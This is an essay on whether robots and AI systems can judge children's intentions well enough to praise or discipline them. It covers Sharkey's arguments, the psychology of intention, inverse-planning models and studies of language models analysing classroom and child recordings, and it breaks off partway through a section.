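# Can Machines Judge Children's Behaviour? Intention, Context and the Choice Between Praise and Discipline

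## The case against letting machines judge children's behaviour

Adults who look after children constantly judge their behaviour. They work out what a child was trying to do, then praise, correct or stop the behaviour, or let it pass. Robot ethicists ask whether a machine could take over any of this, and the question has become more practical now that companies put talking robots into homes and schools. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, has argued in detail that machines should not do this.

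Sharkey (2016), in *Should we welcome robot teachers?*, points out that a quiet child may be studying or sullenly refusing to take part, and a loud child may be contributing to the discussion or interfering with it. A teacher who saw and heard the children clearly could still make the mistake of praising the sulking child for working hard or telling off the one who was contributing. Children also change quickly, so a correct judgement soon goes out of date. A child who was studying a minute ago can be leading the disruption now.

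Behaviour here means what an observer or a sensor can record of what a child does, without any account of why. Intention is what the child was trying to do. A silent child, for example, may want to finish the exercise or may want no part in it. Behaviour is ambiguous when it fits two or more intentions that call for different responses.

### Who would need such judgements

Robot teachers are the obvious case, though there are few working examples and they are more limited than they look. Saya, a humanoid robot that gave lessons on levers in Japanese classrooms, could tell a class to be quiet while pulling an angry face. But Sharkey explains that an operator in a control room was watching the pupils through cameras, so a person judged their behaviour. Rubi, a robot that taught toddlers vocabulary, ran without an operator for two weeks. It chose when to change games by counting the faces in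 front of it and the touches it had received in the past minute. Those counts measure behaviour, but they don't show whether a child who wandered off was bored, tired or upset.

Child-minding robots raise the same need at home. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, also at Sheffield, looked at the machines that South Korean and Japanese manufacturers were then making for small children. Eight of these could talk to some extent and recognise simple spoken commands. PaPeRo, made by the electronics company NEC, could tell a pat from a blow, set quizzes and mark the answers, and it joked or danced when it got stuck in a conversation. Some products were closer to talking toys. A Hello Kitty robot could recognise children's faces and call them by name, and a website selling it recommended it to people without much time to spend with their child.

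The products of 2026 are more fluent, but most are still tutors and companions. *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远* (潘 and 赵, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, cites one company's co-founder as saying that most robots for children focus on education and companionship. A specialist at another firm said that its plush-looking robot Babu could decide for itself when to do what, such as greeting people when they come home. That is well short of judging whether a child deserves to be told off. People in the industry admitted that home robots were expensive and at an early stage, and ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes helpful, lifelike home robots as still mostly a pipe dream.

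Jungco (2026), in *US Firm's Humanoid Robot Teaching Assistant to Support 500 Students in 2026*, describes Realbotix's plan to place a humanoid robot and an AI tutor in a New York school district. Parolari (2026), in *Un robot humanoide comenzará a participar en clases de inteligencia artificial*, identifies the district as Salamanca and notes that there were no results yet on whether pupils learn more. The American start-up Mind Children says that its humanoid, Codey, will work with teachers and families, not replace them. Kowal (2026), in *Humanoid, z którym zostawisz dzieci i dziadków*, calls this a familiar claim and suspects that robots will replace people in such jobs if the opportunity arises. Norden (2026), in *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI*, reports that a public backlash has stalled a scheme to send a humanoid robot into the schools of a US city.

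News On Japan's *Humanoid Robot Brings AI Into the Classroom* reports that in September a high-school class in Mishima, Japan, talked with a robot called Miroki, which runs ChatGPT and uses a camera to recognise facial expressions. ChatGPT uses a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. Many current models also take in images, sound or video. No comparable model was available for the robots of 2010 or 2016.

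Sharkey points out that even a robot serving as a classroom companion, rather than a teacher, might have to make decisions about a child's learning or performance. She wondered in 2016 whether robots might one day sort and monitor children's behaviour, keep a record of disruption and alert the teacher. School software with access to a camera could do all of that without a robot body, and it would have to decide whether a loud child was being disruptive.

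### The argument

Sharkey's argument is spread across the 2010 paper, the 2016 paper and *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), a survey of attempts at moral machines. Put together, its steps are as follows.

1. Whoever is in charge of children must encourage some of what they do, discourage some of it, and sometimes stop it.
2. Doing so well and fairly requires telling kinds of conduct apart and understanding the intentions behind them.
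3. Machines cannot do this.
4. Preset rules are no substitute, because programmers cannot foresee the variety of a classroom.
5. Training will not supply the missing understanding, because a moral sense may rest on biology.

Therefore nobody should put machines in charge of children.

The argument starts with what a job such as teaching requires, whether a person or a machine does it. Sharkey finds it hard to imagine a robot working as a teacher without authority over the class. It would have to recognise and prevent disruption, and recognise and reward good behaviour and successful learning. A minder at home has to do much the same, and may have to stop a child from running into traffic. In 2017 Sharkey extended the point to robots that care for older people and to a robot bartender, which would have to decide whom to serve.

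In their 2010 paper, Sharkey and Sharkey use research on infants to illustrate the link between responding and understanding. Babies who meet something unfamiliar look to their carer's face to find out what to do. In one experiment, ten-month-olds came to the edge of an apparent sheer drop, made safe by a clear panel. They crawled on towards a toy if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. Sharkey and Sharkey grant that it is fairly easy to build a robot that smiles and frowns. But the robot would also have to recognise what the child was about to do, and then determine whether that was sensible for this child in these circumstances. A machine could manage the first without the second. Similarly, a child who has lost a toy and a child who has suffered abuse may both be crying, but "cheer up" is a poor response to the child who has been abused. By 2016,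 the reasons given also included fairness and the need to anticipate what pupils will probably do next.

Sharkey takes her reasons for thinking that machines cannot judge children's behaviour from a debate about weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued against letting robots make lethal decisions because robots lack common sense, a view of the larger picture and "understanding of the intentions behind people's actions". Sharkey observes that robot teachers lack the same things, though their decisions would not be lethal. She relies on what everyone could see of the robots of the time, and does not cite a trial in which a machine tried and failed to tell studying from sulking.

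The 2017 paper adds a reason why the classroom is harder for machines than some other places where computers already help with decisions. A medical advice program is given its information, but a robot among children has to gather its own through sensors and work out the social meaning while things are still happening. Sharkey holds that moral competence matters most where the situation is ambiguous and there is no single correct answer.

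Sharkey argues that preset rules, which specify in advance what a machine should do under stated conditions, could not cover everything that happens in a classroom. Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account, has produced several systems that use roughly this kind of rule. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, software that checks each action against stored constraints and allows only the permitted ones. Sharkey argues that a similar device could tell a robot teacher when to praise and when to scold only as far as the programmer had anticipated both the situations and the right responses, and that a classroom produces too many of both to anticipate.

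A small experiment described in her later survey illustrates the problem. Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed a robot to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. When two of them approached the hole at once, the rescuer sometimes dithered between them because nobody had given it a way to choose. The arena had only one hazard. A classroom rule about calling out answers would have to cover both quizzes, where calling out may be welcome, and tests, where it may not be.

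The alternative to writing rules is to let the machine learn from examples. Sharkey found many proposals for doing this but very little that worked. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had come closest. They collected stories from members of the public about fetching a medicine from a pharmacy, and a program used them to work out which events may follow which. A simulated character then received a reward for each step that fitted the pattern and a punishment for each that did not. It learned to obtain the drug legitimately instead of stealing it. Sharkey objected that this was only one scenario, that people had selected it and set the rewards, and that it was unclear whether the method would ever extend to moral life in general. Other researchers had suggested that machines might learn human norms from novels, conversations and films. Language models have since learned in roughly that way, on a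 scale that nobody had tried when she wrote.

She also has a more fundamental doubt about training, beyond its early results. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the biology of attachment in mammals, to suggest that a machine without a living body may lack the basis for a moral sense.

Sharkey opposes fully fledged robot teachers, but she supports robots that let a distant human teacher reach a class that would otherwise have no teacher. She gives robot companions at most a cautious welcome. In 2017 she compared two policies, continuing to try to build robots with moral abilities and keeping robots out of roles that require them. She saw some benefit in both and called the second more responsible.

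### What kind of claim each premise makes

The premises rest on different kinds of evidence. The claim that machines cannot read children's intentions is empirical, and it is the premise most likely to become outdated. Sharkey wrote in 2016 that her conclusions depended on what robots could do then or were likely to do soon, and might need revisiting if far more capable robots appeared. The 2010 paper looked five to fifteen years ahead, a period that ended in 2025. In 2017 Sharkey conceded that nobody can prove that robots will remain unable to understand human social situations in the near future, though she saw little convincing evidence to the contrary.

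Whether programmers can foresee enough of what happens in a classroom is also largely an empirical question, although it raises the philosophical question of whether any list of rules could be complete. The claim that fair treatment requires a grasp of intentions is mainly philosophical, since it is about what fairness is, and no measurement of robots will settle it. The premise about training is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Biologists can find out how caring works in mammals, but whether something without that biology could come to the same understanding by another route is a philosophical question. Few people would dispute the claim that being in charge involves encouraging and stopping children, which is close to a description of the job.

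Getting from the premises to the conclusion also requires the value judgement that misreading children is serious enough to disqualify a machine, whatever good it does.

### The exchange with Joanna Bryson

In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, one of a set of published commentaries on the 2010 paper, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, accused it of exaggeration. She agreed with much of the paper but thought its picture of harm was so extreme that readers might ignore its sound warnings too. She expected robots to add to human care far more often than they replaced it, much as television does. She also expected manufacturers to sell their robots as toys or monitoring devices, with disclaimers on the box, because no company would want to be liable for damage to a child. Bryson disputed the prediction that spending too long with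 robots would damage children emotionally, but she did not argue that a robot could judge what a child was up to.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied in the same journal with *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*. They said they had deliberately taken the extreme case, as engineers push a system to breaking point and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. They also noted that two other commentators, Castellano and Peters, had said that one of the first things a parent would require of a robot minder is that it understand what children are doing and intend to do.

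Sharkey and Sharkey conceded to Bryson and others that robot nannies would more likely arrive by stealth than through false advertising, as parents discovered for themselves that the toy keeps a child busy. This makes the argument's conclusion, that people should not put a machine in charge, harder to act on, because there may be no point at which anybody decides to do so. Sharkey and Sharkey mention an NEC video in which a young girl sits alone while her mother, who is elsewhere, telephones the robot, which then goes and finds the girl.

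## Behaviour, intention and the reasons children act

The second step of Sharkey's argument is that nobody can manage children well and fairly without understanding the intentions behind what they do. Suppose Oscar, who is four, knocks over a tower Ruth has built. A camera would record his arm moving and the blocks falling. He may have tripped, or been running without looking. He may have thought the crash was the best part of the game. He may have wanted the teacher to look at him, or wanted Ruth to cry.

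### What an intention is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three uses of the word. Oscar can intend to knock the tower down after lunch, he can push it with the intention of making Ruth cry, and he can push it intentionally, meaning on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how the three fit together. Most now treat intention as a state of mind that explains the action, but Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* revived the subject, did not. Richter's *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* explains that she held intentional actions to be those about which it makes sense to ask "Why did you do that?" The answer gives the point the person saw in the act, and there was no such point if Oscar tripped.

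*Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes experiments that identified five ingredients in what ordinary people mean by acting intentionally. People think that someone intends to do something when that person wants an outcome and believes the action will lead to it. To call the action intentional, they look for that intention, along with awareness of the act and enough skill to carry it out. In one experiment, a novice at darts hit a very difficult target on his first throw. Most students (77%) agreed that he had wanted to hit it, but only 16% said that he had hit it intentionally. Skill matters a good deal with small children, who often can't do what they are trying to do. Oscar, for example, might have been trying to add a block to the top.

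An intention is a commitment to do something, which a person forms because they want an outcome and believe the action will help bring it about. A desire can be for anything and needs no commitment, so Oscar can want the tower gone all morning without intending to touch it. His motive is the desire that leads him to act. Two children who push over a tower on purpose may have different motives. Sharkey seems to include motives when she writes about intentions, since a studying child and a sulking child may both be sitting quietly on purpose.

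Foreseeing a result is also different from intending it. Malle and Nelson give the example of a dentist who knows the treatment will hurt. Oscar might pull out the bottom block because he needs it for his garage, knowing the tower will fall and not caring. He may still deserve blame for the fall. The Stanford entry describes someone paid to pump water into a house who carries on after realising the water is poisoned. According to the entry, this person poisons the household intentionally without having intended to.

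A single movement can also be intentional in one respect and not in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that an action is something a person does that is intentional "under some description". If Oscar ran to the window without looking, he meant to run but not to knock over the tower. Being furious with Ruth would not prove that he meant to knock it over, because he could still have tripped over the rug.

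### Five readings of one fallen tower

Teachers would differ over the details, but the readings call for responses along these lines.

| Reading | What Oscar was trying to do | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Walk past, until he tripped | Check that both children are all right and help them rebuild |
| Carelessness | Get to the window fast | Remind him to look where he is going, and have him help rebuild |
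| Play | Make a good crash | Explain that Ruth wasn't playing that game, and show him how to ask first |
| Attention | Get the teacher to look | See to Ruth first, keep the reaction to him small, and notice him when he asks properly |
| Hurt | Upset Ruth | Stop him, tell him that it was wrong, find out what led to it, and have him make amends |

A response that misjudges why a child acted can be harmful as well as ineffective. A long telling-off is a form of attention, so if Oscar wanted attention, it may teach him to do the same tomorrow. If he tripped, it blames him for an accident.

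The readings can also combine, as when Oscar plans to wreck the tower but trips into it before he gets the chance. Malle and Nelson tested a case like this on 72 students, using a story about a woman who plans to annoy a colleague by telephoning at six in the morning. In one version she makes the call, and in the other she dials her mother's number but a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. On a scale from 0 to 7, average blame ratings were 5.7 for the deliberate call and 1.5 for the accidental one. The students blamed her plan about equally in both versions (5.3 and 4.9). A fair teacher would likewise have to judge Oscar's plan separately from what he did.

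### What is different about children

Malle and Nelson describe intentions as typically coming from reasoning and involving commitment, but a four-year-old's push may involve little of either. Anscombe allowed that people do some things intentionally for no particular reason, so a child who says "I don't know" when asked why he did something may be answering accurately. He may also lack the words, or have guessed which answer will get him into less trouble. Someone who insists on finding a definite intention may therefore attribute one to the child that he never had.

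Children's understanding of other people's intentions also develops with age, which affects how far an adult can rely on Ruth's account of what happened. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) describes the classic evidence, which comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He told children about a well-meaning character who accidentally broke 15 cups and a badly behaved character who accidentally broke one cup. Children of six and seven thought the first character was naughtier, while older children chose the second. Piaget concluded that children judge by results at first and by intentions only later.

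Later researchers found that the change happens earlier than he had thought. Hilton and Kuhlmeier (2019), in *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation*, review studies in which even nine-month-olds were more impatient with someone who would not share than with someone who could not. In an experiment close to Oscar's case, preschoolers shared more with a puppet that had knocked over their toys by accident than with one that had done it on purpose. Children do worse when they hear a story than when they watch the events, probably because a story gives them fewer cues and more to remember. Preschoolers also took more account of intention when researchers asked whether a character was good or bad than when they asked whether the action was okay.

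Young children find carelessness harder to judge. In one of the studies that Hilton and Kuhlmeier review, three-year-olds rated negligent characters as if they had done harm deliberately. In another, three-year-olds excused accidents that nobody could have foreseen, but only six- and seven-year-olds judged foreseeable accidents less harshly than deliberate harm. If Oscar was running without looking, Ruth may honestly report that he did it on purpose.

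### Asking what the behaviour achieves

Schools have a formal procedure, called functional behavioural assessment, for finding out why a child keeps doing something. They have traditionally used it for pupils with disabilities, but the U.S. Department of Education's *Using Functional Behavioral Assessments to Create Supportive Learning Environments* (2024) recommends it for any pupil whose behaviour interferes with learning. For Oscar, the assessment would go roughly like this.

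1. Staff describe the behaviour in terms that anyone could observe and count. "Knocks over other children's buildings" will do, and "is spiteful" will not.
2. They record when and where it happens, when it does not, and who is there. They also talk to his parents and teachers, and to Oscar if that is appropriate.
3. They set out what came just before each episode (the antecedent), the behaviour itself, and what followed (the consequence).
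4. They form a hypothesis about the function, which is what the behaviour gets for him. Usually this means obtaining something, such as attention or a toy, or escaping something, such as a difficult task. *A Narrative Review on Prevention and Early Intervention of Challenging Behaviors* adds a sensory category, for behaviour that is rewarding in itself or helps a child cope with boredom or anxiety.
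5. They test the hypothesis. In the experimental version, which *Telehealth-enabled behavioral treatment for problem behaviors in boys with fragile X syndrome* describes, analysts compare how often the behaviour occurs in a test condition and in ordinary play. An adult might turn to Oscar every time he knocked something over in some sessions, and simply play with him in others. If he knocked over far more in the first kind, that would support the idea that attention keeps the behaviour going.

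Staff then teach the child another way to get the same thing. The department's examples include a pupil who calls others names at break because he wants friends and doesn't know how to approach them, and another who talks during silent writing because writing is hard.

The test in the last step matters because observation alone often leads to the wrong function. Rinaldi, Mayart and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Processing Profiles and Observed Behaviour*, analysed 7,560 recorded episodes from 70 children with autism, intellectual disability or both. They treat every function that a practitioner assigned as a hypothesis, with good reason. In one earlier study they cite, observation and experiment agreed for only one of six people. In another, the consequence that observers saw most often was what maintained the behaviour in only three of twelve cases. The usual mistake was to name attention,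 which was the most common consequence for eight people but which experiments confirmed for only two. Adults tend to react when a child hits someone, so observers record attention even when the child wasn't seeking it. Both earlier studies were small and dealt with severe behaviour, and agreement was better when observation and experiment both took place in the child's usual setting.

Even a confirmed function is not quite the same as an intention. It describes what sustains a behaviour over many episodes, and a child may keep doing something that brings attention without ever thinking of it as a way to get attention. The department's guidance blurs this distinction by treating "function" and "purpose" as the same thing. The procedure mostly replaces the question of what Oscar meant with the question of what he gains and how else he could gain it, which is often more useful to a teacher planning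 next week. But the answer can't settle whether Oscar deserves a telling-off for knocking over today's tower, because he may usually do it for attention and still have tripped this time.

### How well adults read children

Adults agree closely about behaviour when they use a clear definition. In the fragile X trial, a second observer scored part of each boy's video, and the reliability between the two sets of counts was above 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement.

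People agree less about intention. Malle and Nelson report that when people judged whether each of 20 described behaviours was intentional, they agreed strongly on 13. On the other seven, between 27% and 63% said "intentional". Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the original rating study with samples of 46 and 817 and again found high agreement overall. But these people were judging short written descriptions, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right. They also agreed less on the ambiguous cases, which are the ones that worry Sharkey.

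Tired or angry adults probably judge intention less accurately. Malle and Nelson argue that anger pushes people towards seeing an act as deliberate, and that anger left over from something else might have the same effect. Hilton and Kuhlmeier cite evidence that adults with a lot on their minds are more likely to report accidents as intentional. A teacher with a noisy class at the end of the day may be both tired and angry. The Department of Education adds that perceptions of misbehaviour can reflect implicit bias, including racial bias, rather than what the pupil did.

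Some people see hostility in ambiguous acts more readily than others do, a tendency that psychologists, notably Kenneth Dodge, have studied as hostile attribution bias. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support* describes a typical measure, in which children see six illustrated vignettes, such as one where a ball hits them, and choose between explanations like "the ball slipped" and "the student was being mean". The score is the share of hostile choices. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis of 219 results that found a small-to-moderate link between this bias and aggression in children (an average difference of 0.33 standard deviations).

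Seeing hostile intent in others is common enough in very young children to be normal. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* found it in just over two-thirds of the four-year-olds in a Brazilian study, although a yes-or-no question about whether the character was mean may have raised the figure. Those children were no more aggressive than the others at six or seven. Mothers who saw hostile intent were more likely to have children who saw it too. Adults evidently differ in this tendency as well, so whether a child's behaviour is interpreted charitably may depend on which adult is judging it.

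Adults can also disagree about how to respond when the behaviour is plain. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2022, with 332 American parents of children aged 3 to 12. Each watched a video of a young woman losing a guessing game to a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and imagined their own child in her place. In some versions she gave up quietly, and in others she swore at the device, or shook or slammed it, or both. On a five-point scale, parents' readiness to reprimand averaged 3.57 after aggression and 2.18 after quiet defeat. The type of device made no clear difference to whether they would reprimand the child or take the device away.

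When parents described in their own words what they would do about the aggression, about a quarter said they would reprimand or correct the child. Nearly a fifth would use it to teach something, and about a tenth would offer encouragement. Of all the concerned parents, 29% mentioned a lack of patience or perseverance and 24% mentioned aggression or rudeness. The study measured how parents expected to respond to an actress, which may not match what they do at home. Still, it suggests that people could read a child correctly and disagree a lot about how to respond.

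None of this research checks adults' interpretations against what the child was trying to do, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so with a four-year-old. Sharkey may be right that the best teachers are good at judging children's intentions, but nobody has measured how good, so it is unclear what standard a machine would have to meet.

### Which decisions need the intention

If Oscar is about to throw a block at Ruth's head, an adult should stop him whether he is angry or playing catch. Sharkey lists preventing dangerous acts separately from reward and punishment. In 2017 she asked whether the robot that kept others out of a hole was making an ethical decision or a safety one, and observed that the task required an understanding of physical surroundings but no interpretation of a social situation. The same is true of much child-minding. Safety decisions do sometimes require social judgement,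 since rough play and a real fight can look alike and only the fight needs breaking up. But if the intervention is brief and gentle, stopping a game by mistake does little harm.

For other decisions, the teacher needs to know only the result or the pattern. Ruth needs comforting however the tower fell. If the rule is that any child who knocks something over helps to rebuild it, the teacher can apply it without accusing anyone. If towers keep falling near the door, a record of when and where they fell is enough for the teacher to decide to move the blocks.

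Sharkey's premise does hold for praise, blame and punishment. Telling Oscar off means telling him that he did something wrong, which is false if he tripped. Punishing every child who knocks over a tower would be even-handed, but it would still be unfair to a child who tripped. Preschoolers themselves treat someone who causes harm by accident more kindly than someone who does it on purpose.

Even here, an adult who did not see what happened can act fairly without working out the intention. The teacher can look after Ruth, ask both children what happened, get Oscar to help rebuild, and withhold blame. The teacher has to recognise what they don't know, which is easier than understanding Oscar, though not trivial. But a child who meant to hurt someone will sometimes get away with it, and the child he hurt may notice.

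## How machines infer what a child is doing and why

The third premise of Sharkey's argument is that machines cannot tell kinds of conduct apart or understand the intentions behind them. A machine built to do this would have to work in stages. Suppose Amina, who is eight, shouts "Seven!" in the middle of a maths lesson. Software turns the sound from a microphone into a description, such as "a child, probably Amina, said 'seven' while the teacher was talking". The machine then has to infer from that description what she was trying to do, which may have been to answer a question or to make her friends laugh.

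If the software transcribes the girl's shout as "heaven", or attributes it to the boy beside her, it has made an error of perception that a better microphone might fix. A better microphone won't help if the software gets the word and the speaker right but marks her as disruptive when the teacher had just asked for the answer, which is an error of interpretation. Sharkey's premise is mostly about interpretation, although several of the best-documented mistakes are perceptual.

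### Working backwards from an act to a goal

Cognitive scientists have a mathematical account of how to infer a goal from actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may be rushing to her next errand after posting a letter. Baker and colleagues reverse the process of planning, which goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. They start with the actions and assess how well each possible goal would explain them, a method they call inverse planning.

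*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the core of it in one line:

P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given what someone did, is proportional to how likely the act would be if the person had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. Dividing each candidate goal's product by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to one.

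The following figures for calling out in class are invented. Of the children who might call out, 20% mean to disrupt the lesson and 80% mean to contribute. A child who means to disrupt calls out half the time, while a child who means to contribute usually raises a hand and calls out one time in ten.

| | Means to disrupt | Means to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.2 | 0.8 |
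| Probability of calling out | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The chance that a child who calls out means to disrupt is 0.10 divided by 0.18, or 56%. If the teacher has just asked the class an open question, keen children are much more likely to call out, so the 0.1 becomes 0.4 and the second product becomes 0.32. The chance that Amina means to disrupt then falls to 0.10 divided by 0.42, or 24%, even though she has made exactly the same sound.

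This shows fairly precisely how the right decision depends on context. A machine could take the context into account if it had data showing that the teacher had asked an open question and how much difference that makes, but the formula supplies neither. The result also depends on the starting figure. If Amina's behaviour on other days led the machine to start at 50% instead of 20%, the chance of disruption with no open question would be 83%.

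Baker and colleagues base the probability of an act given a goal on a principle of rationality, the expectation that people will choose reasonably efficient ways of getting what they want. They tested this with animations of an agent moving through simple mazes. Their model penalises every move until the agent reaches its goal, so efficient routes are likely and wasteful ones unlikely. In three experiments, they asked people to judge the agent's goal while it was moving, to judge afterwards what its goal had been, and to predict where it would go next. They compared these responses with their models and found quantitative evidence that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in mazes.

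The usual formula for the agent's choices has one adjustable number, β, which sets how reliably it picks the cheapest option:

P(act | goal) = e^(−β × cost of the act) ÷ the sum of e^(−β × cost) over all the acts available

Here the cost of an act is the cost of the best route to the goal that starts with that act. The agent hardly ever wastes a step when β is large, and moves almost at random when β is near zero.

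The value of β matters for children because the less efficiently a child pursues what he wants, the less any one movement reveals about it. Suppose Oscar, the four-year-old from the fallen tower example, is standing between the tower and the window, and an observer thinks he is equally likely to want either. He takes one step towards the tower. If he wanted the window, that would add two steps to his route, one out and one back. With β at 1, the observer should now be 88% sure that he wants the tower. With β at 0.1, which describes someone who wanders a lot, the observer should be only 55% sure. A machine tuned to purposeful adults would therefore be too confident about what Oscar wants.

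### What the method assumes about people

The 2009 models assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, but children often act on mistaken beliefs about their situation. Amina, for example, may have thought the teacher was still taking answers. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a version that infers an agent's beliefs together with its goal, so its candidate explanations can include "wanted to contribute and believed it was her turn".

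Children also fail at what they are trying to do. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, allowed for this by modelling agents that plan and replan as they go, instead of working out a perfect plan at the start. Their program inferred goals accurately even when the agent failed or had to double back, and it did better than the older methods they compared it with. In principle, such a program could infer that Oscar was trying to add a block to the tower he knocked down. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to social goals, which are closer to what a teacher wants to know about Oscar and Ruth. Their model inferred, for example, whether one agent was helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill.

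*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from situations described in words, acknowledges that the standard formula allows for random departures from the best choice but doesn't model other forms of approximate rationality. This is a problem for judging children, because a tired four-year-old's choices differ from an adult's by more than random noise. Accidents are even harder to fit in, because a child who trips has not chosen a bad way to reach a goal. The machine would need to treat "he tripped" as a separate explanation and get its probability from something other than a model of planning.

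The list of candidate goals must also include the right one. If Amina shouted because a wasp had landed on her arm, the calculation above would still divide the probability between disrupting and contributing. Baker and colleagues describe goal inference as an ill-posed problem because the observations alone do not determine the answer. Solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what people want and a search through potentially very many explanations.

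A machine can in principle infer goals from behaviour, and programs have done so in small artificial worlds. Classrooms are harder because someone has to supply the possible explanations for a child's behaviour, their probabilities and the relevant circumstances. Language models are promising because they have been trained on many accounts of why people do things, but this does not show how well they interpret a recording of a real child.

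### Language models and recordings of classrooms

Platt, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?*, built a system that analyses classroom video in stages. One program reduces each student to 25 points on the body, and another estimates where the student is looking. The system then deletes the video to protect privacy and passes only the coordinates to a language model, QwQ-32B, which writes a timeline of each student's posture and attention.

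The students were at university, so the task was probably easier than it would be with small children. Even so, instructors reported "dead zones" in some rooms where the system misinterpreted students or missed them altogether. Those are mostly failures of perception. The language model also persistently classed students who looked to the left as distracted, when they could have been looking at a second screen. The gaze direction may have been accurate, but the model lacked information about the room, much as a machine listening to Amina might lack the information that the teacher had asked a question.

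Platt and colleagues propose giving the model the positions of the board, screens and door. That should help with the second screen, but not when a teacher says "look at what Ben has made" and everybody turns round, because the system keeps no record of what anyone says. It also took about 2.7 hours to process an hour of video on a single graphics card, so it could inform a teacher's planning but not respond to a student during the lesson. In April 2026 a formal comparison with about 15 human evaluators was still under way. The preliminary finding that the system detects shifts in behaviour is based on the researchers' own comparison of videos and summaries.

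Machines are much better at recognising what a child is doing, in a narrow sense, than at inferring why. Platt and colleagues cite an earlier system that correctly identified classroom behaviour 84% of the time, using five categories that included raising a hand, looking down and turning around. A pupil who turns around may be whispering or borrowing a ruler, and the categories don't distinguish the two.

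Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal LLMs 'See' Science Instruction?*, tested whether models can recognise purpose, though in teachers rather than children. They collected 113 clips of school science lessons from YouTube. Two researchers agreed on what the teacher was mainly doing in each: framing a big idea, drawing out what pupils already thought, helping them make sense of an activity, or pressing them to explain something with evidence. Eight models then had to choose which of these four purposes each clip showed.

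InternVL3-78B scored highest, at 53.6%, using video frames as well as the transcript. Always choosing the most common category would have scored about a third. Adding video frames improved the scores of most models that could process them, by up to 7.1 percentage points when the models had no examples or instructions to reason step by step. In one clip, for example, the transcript alone looked like a lecture, but the video showed pupils with their hands up.

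The mistakes are more informative than the score. In one case, a teacher asked what the class thought would happen when two objects were dropped. InternVL3 interpreted this as an attempt to find out what the pupils thought, a sensible reading of the words. According to the two researchers, the teacher was introducing the phenomenon the lesson would cover. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models fail to separate "what is said from why it is said". They also found that models sometimes reached the correct answer on poor evidence, for example by labelling a clip as pressing for explanation only because the teacher had asked pupils to explain.

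Shen and colleagues describe some of the models' wrong answers as defensible. The two researchers settled the labels by discussion and did not report how often they had initially disagreed, though they had been split over at least one clip. A score of 100% might therefore mean only that a model matched these two people's reading of borderline lessons.

### Language models and recordings of young children

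*Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026) studied children much nearer Oscar's age, a little over four on average. It used 163 recordings of 38 children playing and talking with an examiner. Some were autistic, some had other developmental delays and some had neither. Trained coders had scored each recording on a standard clinical measure by answering a chain of yes-or-no questions, and the models had to answer the same questions.

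Two parts of the measure concerned speech: whether the child kept up a back-and-forth conversation on a topic, and whether the child's speech was repetitive or echoed. The main figure was balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each possible outcome so that common outcomes do not dominate.

| Part of the measure | Best model without examples | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation on a topic | 33.6% | 14.3% |
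| Repetitive or echoed speech | 26.3% | 16.7% |

Four worked examples raised the conversation figure to 37.9%. A model got credit only if it answered every question on the coder's path correctly. Gemma 4, the strongest model overall, scored 84.2% on the first conversation question but between 44% and 67% on the later ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Prescott and colleagues examined the questions with the worst results and found errors of both perception and interpretation. In one recording, a child said "A cookie!" but the speech recognition software transcribed it as "I'm cookie". The language model treated this as an odd way for a child to refer to themselves and counted it as unusual speech, which was reasonable given the transcript. In another recording, the examiner asked which door to open, the child said "number one", and the examiner asked where number one was. The transcript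 was correct, but the model did not count the second question as part of the same exchange because it applied a stricter test than the coding rules did.

Labels showing whether the child or the examiner was speaking improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons. Gemma did about as well as chance when it had only the audio. A home or classroom with several children talking at once would presumably be harder than a session with one child wearing a microphone.

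In *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo (2026) asked three speech-language pathologists, who assess and treat communication problems, to review a multimodal model's analysis of parents interacting with children under three. Five families filmed themselves at home. The model first listed what the parent and child did, what sounds they made and where they looked, and then judged the quality of the interaction.

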